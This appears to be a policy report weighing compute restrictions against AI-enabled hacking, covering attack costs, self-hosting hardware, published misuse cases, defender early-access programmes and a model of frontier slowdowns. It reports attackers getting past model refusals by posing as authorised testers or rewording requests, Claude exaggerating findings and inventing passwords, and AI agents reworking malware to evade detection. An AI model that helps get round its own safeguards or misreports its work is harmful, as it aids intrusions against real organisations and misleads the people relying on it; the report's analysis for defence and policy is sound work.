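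Fewer chips may have been smuggled in 2026, because prosecutors have broken up the largest known scheme and Megaspeed can no longer buy from Nvidia. But smuggled hardware was still being found late in the year. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte traced a server reportedly in Shanghai, which contained banned Nvidia chips, to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Seizures can't show whether smuggling is rising or falling, because customs officers can find more just by searching harder.

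Customs data for 2026 would be a better test. A smaller gap between Chinese and Malaysian records would suggest that less smuggling was going through Malaysia, but smugglers could have switched to routes through other countries. C4ADS has already traced diverted shipments through Vietnam and India, so researchers would need to compare China's records with those of all its likely suppliers.

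## What attackers need to run a model, and what they are known to use

A hacker needs very little compute to run an existing AI model. Stopping all chip smuggling into China would delay the next Chinese models by a few weeks, but a hacking group can run the current ones on about 16 chips, or pay a hosting company less than $100 to run one during a long attempt to break into a network.

### The price of one attempt

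For its July study, AISI also calculated the cost of a full run of 100 million tokens with each model on its 32-step simulated network.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs that $10,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 117 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8,400 |

These figures use the model developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its own costs may have differed.

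The 8,400 DeepSeek runs could be worth less to an attacker than the 117 Opus runs, because DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't get as far into the network. Repeating an attack helps only if each run has some chance of success. If that chance is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For a model that always gets stuck at the same step, $p$ is zero and extra runs are wasted.

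Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs for UK AISI and CAISI. If its true chance of success is 10 per cent, an attacker would need 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If each run cost $85, as an Opus run does, the 22 runs would cost $1,870. But ten runs are too few to estimate the true chance precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 45 per cent. At the low end, each success would cost about $34,000 on average, and breaking into a defended network would cost more.

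The open-weight models are better value for easy tasks. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on the tasks they shared. An attacker can save money by using a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for the hard steps.

### The hardware for a private copy

An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves records with the company that runs it. A private copy avoids this, but the attacker needs enough memory to hold the whole model. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

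$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes, which is also the size that Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, gives for the weights. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them can just hold the weights. That leaves only 10 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, which is too little for a long attack. H200s usually come eight to a machine, so a practical set-up would be two machines with 16 chips.

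At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, those 16 chips would cost $480,000. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day. A state hacking unit or a successful ransomware gang could afford either. A poorer group could use a smaller model, or keep K3's weights in a server's ordinary memory, which needs no restricted chips but is far slower.

Export controls are poorly suited to stopping purchases this small. The American rule of November 2026 covers data centres that give Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s, 47 times the compute of this set-up. The Chinese institutions that C4ADS investigated bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. If all of those were H200s, they would be enough to run three private copies of K3.

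### Where compute does limit attackers

Compute starts to matter when an attacker wants to run a great many operations at once. For each token, a model performs about two calculations per parameter that it uses. A 100-million-token run of K3 therefore takes at most

$$2 \times 2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{8} = 5.6 \times 10^{20}$$

calculations. Sixteen chips would finish that in about a day if they worked as efficiently as they do in training. The true figure could be much lower, because most models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. On the other hand, chips are less efficient at writing text than at training.

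Doing a thousand of these runs every day would take up to 16,000 chips. At hosted prices, that many runs would cost $46,000 a day with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Few criminal groups could keep paying the GLM-5.2 bill of almost $17 million a year. China could easily supply the chips, which would provide about 0.6 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can use. Russia, Iran and North Korea would have to buy, rent or smuggle them.

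Searching for unknown flaws can also use all the compute an attacker has. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in a thousand finds a flaw worth exploiting. Each flaw would then cost $46,000 to find with GLM-5.2. A gang might pay for one, while a state could pay for hundreds, and more chips would let the state find them sooner. The gains would shrink as searches repeatedly found the same flaws.

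Training takes far more compute than either. Training Mythos Preview took an estimated $10^{27}$ operations, enough for at least 1.8 million of these K3 runs. A shortage of chips can therefore stop a country from making a leading model while still leaving its hackers plenty of compute to run someone else's.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

The first well-documented case of AI doing most of the work in a state's hacking campaign came in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The model ran on a provider's servers, and the group reached it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

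Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

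Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which Lohn (2026) called "the same boring old tools and techniques" in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thought the real change was AI's ability to try many approaches, which weakens defences built from many imperfect layers. But as of April 2026, Lohn considered AI's boost to Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized".

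### State hackers and criminals in 2026

The cases published since April are more serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In November, Google's threat analysts described what they believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The last row of the table is Google's case, and the other rows are Anthropic's.

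| Attackers | Model | What AI added | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Claude, hosted | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt detected malware, sorted stolen data | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Claude, hosted | Searched for unknown flaws and scouted targets around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations and broke into at least two companies |
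| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Claude, hosted, partly through stolen access | Found ways in, explored networks and extracted data | Took more than a terabyte from one company and data on about 200 of another's customers |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Claude, hosted, through stolen access | Wrote tools and ran many tasks in parallel | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
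| Russian-speaking hackers | Frontier models and locally hosted ones | Wrote exploits from newly published fixes and launched them | Held victim data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites |

The Russian espionage group's methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its main targets were Ukrainian officials and the makers of military drones. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents changed the malware until the product no longer detected it. This work used to slow spies down, and AI made the group faster at it. People still chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the automated routines.

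The Changsha group is the best public example of a long search for flaws. One of its routines continuously examined network device software and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not attribute it to the Chinese state. The operators' manual intrusions all targeted victims in China, although the group also took citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. The case is therefore better evidence of what a few people can do with a hosted model than of a Chinese state campaign against the West.

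Criminals mostly gained speed and volume from AI. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The techniques were familiar, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, and Anthropic found that none of the operations in its report depended on a completely new one.

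Google's case matters most for controls on compute, because the attackers combined frontier models with locally hosted ones. No provider could have stopped the whole operation by closing an account. Google identified the hackers as Russian-speaking from comments in their code, but did not name a group or a state. The attack also left many traces, so automation may have made it easier to detect.

Google's analysts also saw hackers use open-source attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. These free programs divide an intrusion into tasks and pass them to whatever model the user connects, so an attacker can switch models if a provider cuts off access. Google also described a group with links to China that was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

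The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked one such tool, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruders accessed subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes.

In May, Google found a hacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, the first such exploit it had identified. The hacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by discovering it first.

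### North Korea and Iran

In most published cases from North Korea and Iran, AI helped people with ordinary parts of their work. The North Korean group UNC2970 used Google's hosted Gemini to gather information on its targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that by November, Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

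The evidence on Iran is older. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks, lists one Iranian group that used ChatGPT in 2024 to research industrial control devices and another that used Gemini for phishing in January 2025. Both groups used hosted models, and the database classes both cases as AI assisting a human.

Some state hackers have written malware that sends requests to AI models. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first such programs in live operations. According to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, they included malware from the Russian military intelligence group APT28 and from a North Korean group, and the models they used included Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Some of the programs rewrite their own code while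 they run. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* describes a simpler use by suspected Russian hackers, who filled malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations with AI-written decoy code to confuse investigators. Neither use takes much compute, because the model writes only short pieces of code.

### Attacks on someone else's bill

Many criminals don't pay for their compute. A company that builds an AI model into its own products gets an API key, a code that lets its software use the model and lets the provider bill the company for that use. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the company's expense. Using a stolen key also helps hide the attacker, because the requests look to the provider like they come from a legitimate customer.

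The hacktivist in the table ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking gang that had previously extorted hotel booking and financial companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic reports that the gang took keys from one vendor and then used them to run its attacks. Its main goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, which it never did.

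Stolen access is also resold, and buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' own Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

Higher prices for compute would do little to stop attackers who use stolen keys. If a shortage of American data centres doubled the price of hosted models, the key's owner would pay the difference. The owner might notice the theft sooner, or reach a spending limit that cuts the thief off. But higher prices would also make stolen keys worth more, giving criminals another reason to look for them.

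### What companies can and cannot see

Nearly all the detailed cases involve hosted American models, but this doesn't show that attackers prefer them, because AI companies can search only their own customers' requests for signs of hacking. They can't see requests sent to a private copy of GLM-5.3. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that "we only have visibility into Claude usage".

A simple calculation shows how misleading the published mix could be. The real ratio of self-run to hosted operations is

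$$\frac{\text{self-run}}{\text{hosted}} = \frac{\text{reported self-run}}{\text{reported hosted}} \times \frac{\text{share of hosted cases reported}}{\text{share of self-run cases reported}}.$$

The public record can't show whether attackers more often run models themselves or use hosted ones, because nobody knows how likely each kind of case is to come to light. For example, if the record contained nine hosted cases for every self-run one, but hosted cases were ten times as likely to come to light, there would be about 11 self-run operations for every 10 hosted ones.

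Few cases become public, even when the attacker uses a hosted model. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The database of incidents had only 289 entries from all companies and countries between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. One operation can involve many accounts, but the gap is still large. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so they are more dramatic than typical misuse.

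Only 119 of the 289 entries name a model. Investigators who reach a victim after a break-in may find AI-written code without knowing which model wrote it. They are more likely to identify the model if they recover the attackers' own server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on investigations of break-ins and on Google's observations of Gemini users. Google is therefore better placed to find attackers who run their own models than a company that has only its own customer records.

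The published figures suggest that AI's role has grown. *AI Hacking Incidents* counts 80 reported attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. AI carried out some of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, a rise from 16 to 45 per cent. Part of the increase could come from companies looking harder and publishing more. The database also includes fraud with faked voices and videos, which has little to do with finding or exploiting flaws.

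Google's count of zero-days that hackers have used is more independent, since it doesn't rely on an AI company's records of its customers. Otto reports that the count was 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One would expect such a rise if AI were helping attackers find flaws, whichever models they used. But one month is a small sample, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws were found by AI.

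Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This finding is similarly hard to interpret. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from the stronger models, the weaker models may have been good enough, or attackers may have used the stronger ones without Anthropic noticing. The familiar techniques in the published cases fit the idea that weaker models were good enough, but those cases can't rule out the other two explanations.

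### Which attackers a change in compute could reach

A restriction that only made compute scarcer or more expensive would stop very few attackers. If hosted prices doubled, $10,000 would still buy about 108 runs with GLM-5.2 or 4,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Higher hosted prices would not affect groups with private copies. These groups would eventually have to replace broken chips, but 16 chips are easy to find.

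Chinese state hackers are the most exposed to a chip shortage, because it would hold back the Chinese models they can rely on having. A shortage could also limit how many searches for security flaws China runs at once, but this effect is probably small because the government could give its hackers priority, leaving fewer chips for commercial users.

Limits on computing power can affect criminals and Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers mainly by delaying the next American model they could use through an account or the next Chinese model they could download. The Russian group that spied on Ukraine used existing Claude models, so even a complete halt to new data centres would not have prevented that campaign and would not prevent a similar one. A halt could delay attacks that current models do badly, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help.

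Running costs could become more important if attacks use many more tokens. The models AISI tested were still improving at 100 million tokens per run, so attackers have a reason to use more. A run of 10 billion tokens would cost $4,600 with GLM-5.2 at today's prices, which a criminal group could afford occasionally. A thousand of those runs a day would cost $4.6 million, and running them on private hardware could take up to 1.6 million chips, more than half the compute that Chinese developers now have. At that scale, a shortage of chips would limit even China's state hackers.

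## How restrictions affect defenders' time to prepare

A model that can write exploits helps a hacker only where flaws remain. If a hospital has already repaired the flaw a new model would have found, the hacker gains nothing there. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how much defenders can repair before attackers get comparable tools, as well as on how good those tools are.

Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about five months at hacking, defenders who can use a new closed model get a warning. AISI calls this gap "a preparation time". Suppose a defender gets access to a new model $a$ months after its launch, needs $f$ months to find and confirm a flaw and $r$ months to write a repair, and the repair takes $u$ months to reach users. It arrives in time if

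$$a + f + r + u < L,$$

where $L$ is the capability lag.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good at writing exploits, at the end of August. Anthropic's first partners therefore had nearly five months to prepare, and organisations that joined in early June had less than three. Everyone else had to prepare with weaker or more restricted models.

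### Early access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders the model, with about 50 organisations because it expected such abilities to spread before long to people who would misuse them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

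Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has some of the clearest results because it also released the fixes. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all in April, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

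Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found there. These are the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, most without outside review | 5,087 |
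| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2 per cent of all those the models had flagged. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly because they need more time to design patches.

The count of patched flaws was 421 around the start of September, so maintainers were fixing roughly 100 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 reports still open would take about three and a half years to fix. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

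Outside experts have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. In September, Garrity (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, less than half the number on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The number of serious flaws is therefore probably well below what Claude's ratings suggest.

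Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code. With Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and split it into two tiers in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common security work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised hacking models. By September, defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

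That month OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. OpenAI also works with the security firm Trail of Bits on 41 open-source projects. OpenAI says the two help maintainers develop and test patches, rather than just sending them more bug reports.

OpenAI released its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. The model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI also sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun distributing updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

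Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview about seven months earlier. Some of the 81 flaws may be in code written since then, but a stronger model probably also finds old flaws that a weaker one missed. If so, defenders need a new head start with each generation of models.

### When a published fix helps the attacker

Finding a flaw early helps little if users receive the fix late. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw during the patch gap, the time between the fix's publication and its release to users.

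*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports six successful attacks on Firefox by GLM-5.3, each costing about $1,000. The attacks covered every version released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public at the time. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A victim only had to open a web page, which then read a file on the victim's computer and sent it to the attacker. The same method could steal saved passwords.

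The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without breaking in, though they don't consider this strong evidence that a better model or better prompts would fail too.

In Anthropic's earlier study of Firefox patches, the median gap between a fix and its release was 19 days. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit would have 17 days to use it before the release. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a fix that waits a full week still leaves that attacker five days.

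Firefox is also close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically. Companies often have to test a patch before installing it, and many patches require taking a system offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Keeping source code secret doesn't solve the problem either, since Mythos Preview worked from Windows patches and produced its first demonstration of an attack in 31 minutes. Digital Today reports that real attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure.

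A programme such as Glasswing can therefore temporarily increase the danger, because every published fix gives a clue to attackers with a model like GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster, neither of which requires a better model or more chips.

### Whether a limit at home would weaken defence

One argument against a construction limit, made by Kimball, is that it would hurt defenders because foreign attackers would find flaws first. The limit would probably shrink the American lead, but the lead would disappear only if foreign developers kept advancing for months without American models to learn from.

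The other reason is that compute for security work would become scarcer and more expensive. The closest thing to a real example came in spring 2026, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House cited both compute and security. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that new capacity would take time to arrive.

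An Anthropic spokesperson denied any shortage in a statement published in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026): "Compute is not a constraint." Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was extended on 2 June to about 150 new organisations. That was twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed a month earlier. A shortage of compute held defenders back only briefly, if at all.

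Supporters of a limit can reply that defence uses a small share of compute. OpenAI's $1 billion gives a rough idea of the size. OpenAI wants defenders to use the money within six months, according to Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting a chip, which is about one H100e, it would pay for

$$\frac{10^9}{3 \times 4{,}380 \text{ hours}} \approx 76{,}000 \text{ H100e}.$$

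This is about 0.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, or the compute in one 50-megawatt data centre. The true figure is probably lower, since part of the money pays for training and support. Other companies' security work would add to it, but even ten times as much compute would be only 4 per cent of the world's total.

A limit on new data centers would leave enough chips running for this work, and developers could give defenders priority. OpenAI's subsidy shows that a company can choose to do this. Nobody has tested whether companies would still do it in a severe shortage, when other customers might pay more for the same chips.

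Higher prices would hurt some defenders more than others. Once Mozilla had built the test environment, it could try GLM-5.3's attack on each of its weekly releases for about $52,000 a year, or $104,000 if prices doubled. A volunteer project could afford neither. Higher prices would also add more to defenders' bills than to attackers', because defenders have to search all of their code, while an attacker may need only one flaw.

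For open-source software, though, compute isn't the main bottleneck. Anthropic's models had flagged about six times as many possible flaws as outside firms had reviewed, so using more chips to search would mostly have added to the backlog awaiting review. Compute could matter more if models took over checking and repairing flaws, as they have begun to do in Claude Security.

### Time to repair old systems

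Slower progress at the frontier could also help defenders. A lot of useful work, such as replacing software that no longer gets updates or installing patches sooner, doesn't need the newest model. Any delay before attackers get better tools gives defenders more time for this work, even if the American lead shrinks. By the earlier estimate, a six-month pause would give defenders about five extra months, while cutting their head start with the next closed model by about one month.

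There is some evidence that defenders would use the extra time. At the recent rate of about 100 patches a month, open-source maintainers would fix about 500 more of the reported flaws in five months, but most of the backlog would remain. Organisations that run old systems may do even less with the time, because they have already had years of warnings.

### Defenders with open-weight models

Defenders can run open-weight models too, and there is good evidence that these models are useful for security work. GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined a flaw that had a published fix with a second flaw that was not public. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The security firm Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according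 to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Running its own copy of a model also lets a company search its code for flaws without sending the code to an AI provider.

Downloadable models such as GLM-5.2 would remain available if a construction limit made American services more expensive. But they can't replace early access, because attackers can download them on the same day as defenders. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals.

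### Whether anyone can still confine these abilities

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, emphasise defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (22 June 2026) urges organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software and use AI to find flaws. The agencies acknowledge that this advice is not new.

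Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, interprets their warning to mean that keeping hacking models from attackers has become impossible, though they do not say this. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer.

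Uren's main example is a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving the models only vague instructions. He told them that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests as breaking the rules, and he got those through by rewording them. Uren argues that the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine.

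Part of Uren's forecast came true within five months, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5. However, such models still need far more hardware than a desktop computer. A delay is useful even if, as Uren probably rightly argues, nobody can keep such abilities from attackers for good. Mozilla, for example, shipped hundreds of fixes before GLM-5.3 came out.

In October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*. Defenders may have used their head start well, or attackers may have needed more time to start using the model. Investigators could also have missed attacks that used it.

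## Comparing five kinds of restriction

A restriction gives defenders more time only if it holds back the AI models that foreign hackers can get. How much time depends on when the slowdown begins, how large it is, and whether foreign developers slow down too. This section uses a small numerical model to compare policies on these points. It measures capability in months of normal progress, so a frontier at 24 has advanced as far as it would in 24 months with no new restriction.

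### Leaders and followers

The home frontier is the best American model at any date. The followers are the Chinese developers whose open-weight models foreign hackers can download. Every input is an assumption:

- Followers trail the home frontier by six months. Measured lags in hacking mostly fall between four and seven.
- A national limit on data centres starts to slow the home frontier after nine months, because developers can keep using the chips they have and outbid other companies for more. Whitfill and colleagues also expect research efficiency to take months to adjust when compute grows more slowly.
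- From then on, the home frontier advances 30 per cent more slowly. By the earlier estimates, halving the growth of compute would slow hacking ability by 14 to 50 per cent.
- Progress is otherwise steady. This would no longer hold if AI systems took over much of AI research.

Let $L$ be the lag, $w$ the delay before the slowdown and $q$ its size. After $t$ months the home frontier stands at

$$H(t) = t - q\,\max(0,\ t - w).$$

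By month 24 it has spent nine months at full speed and 15 at 70 per cent, so it has made $9 + 10.5 = 19.5$ months of full-speed progress instead of 24.

If followers depend wholly on the home frontier, they reach each level six months after it does. At month 24 they stand where the home frontier stood at month 18:

$$H(18) = 18 - 0.3 \times (18 - 9) = 15.3.$$

Without the limit, they would have made 18 months of progress, so they have lost 2.7 months. They lose nothing before month 15, six months after the home frontier began to slow. The American lead also shrinks, from 6 months of progress to 4.2, because a slower frontier advances less in six months.

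Followers who advance independently stay at 18. The home lead falls from 6 to 1.5, and foreign hackers have the same tools they would have had anyway. If the limit stayed in place, the followers would draw level at month

$$w + \frac{L}{q} = 9 + \frac{6}{0.3} = 29.$$

After that, the world's best models might be open-weight, and hackers would no longer have to wait for them. These models might also have weak safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by May 2026. American developers could copy the Chinese models in turn, so they might not fall far behind.

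People who disagree about pauses largely disagree about which case is more accurate. By the earlier estimate, American models save Chinese developers a little under five months. If so, waiting for a slowed American frontier would remain their fastest route until about month 31, and the dependent case would describe the first two years well. If American models save them only one and a half months, the low end of that estimate, they would progress faster on their own from month 20. The low end may be more realistic for writing exploits, given how quickly GLM-5.3 caught up.

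### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one input at a time. All results are for month 24, and a negative lead means that the followers are ahead.

| Slowdown and when it starts | Home frontier | Progress lost by dependent followers | Home lead over independent followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% from month 9 | 19.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 15% from month 9 | 21.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 50% from month 9 | 16.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
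| 30% from month 3 | 17.7 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| 30% from month 15 | 21.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. A 30 per cent slowdown that starts in month 3 sets dependent followers back as much as a 50 per cent slowdown that starts in month 9, and it sets the home frontier back less. A slowdown that began after month 18 would not reach the followers within two years.

Real followers are probably somewhere between the extremes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose speed is

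$$a + \delta G,$$

where $a$ is the speed of its own research, $G$ is the gap to the leader, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. If it kept the same initial speed through its own research alone, it would need six.

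Gan derived the 81 per cent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, that catching up would take about a year; nobody has measured it. The equation is still useful for intermediate cases. With a 30 per cent slowdown from month 9, and $a$ held constant, followers whose own research supplies a fifth of their normal speed lose 2.6 months by month 24. Those whose research supplies half lose 1.9 months, and those whose research supplies four-fifths lose one month. Followers eventually overtake the leader only if their own research supplies more than 70 per cent of their normal speed, because the slowed leader still moves at 70 per cent.

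### The five policies in numbers

Comparing the policies requires a few more assumptions. Both versions of a national limit slow the home frontier by 30 per cent from month 9, and the international agreement slows every country by the same amount from the same month. If exports continue under a national limit, displaced chips put Chinese developers one month ahead by month 24. A ban that cuts off their foreign chips puts them two months behind, the middle of the earlier range of one to three months for losing all rented chips.

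| Policy | Home frontier at month 24 | Followers if dependent | Followers if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Pause in one state | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| National limit, exports continue | 19.5 | 16.3 | 19 |
| National limit with export ban | 19.5 | 13.3 | 16 |
| Tighter export controls alone | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| International agreement | 19.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The followers' columns apply to China's own hackers and to anyone who downloads Chinese models. For attackers who use American models through an account, the home frontier column also matters, although they get those models only with safeguards.

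### A pause in one state

A pause like New York's does not change the AI capabilities available to any of these attackers at any date, because developers can run the same chips in another state. It would start to matter if enough states and towns adopted similar pauses.

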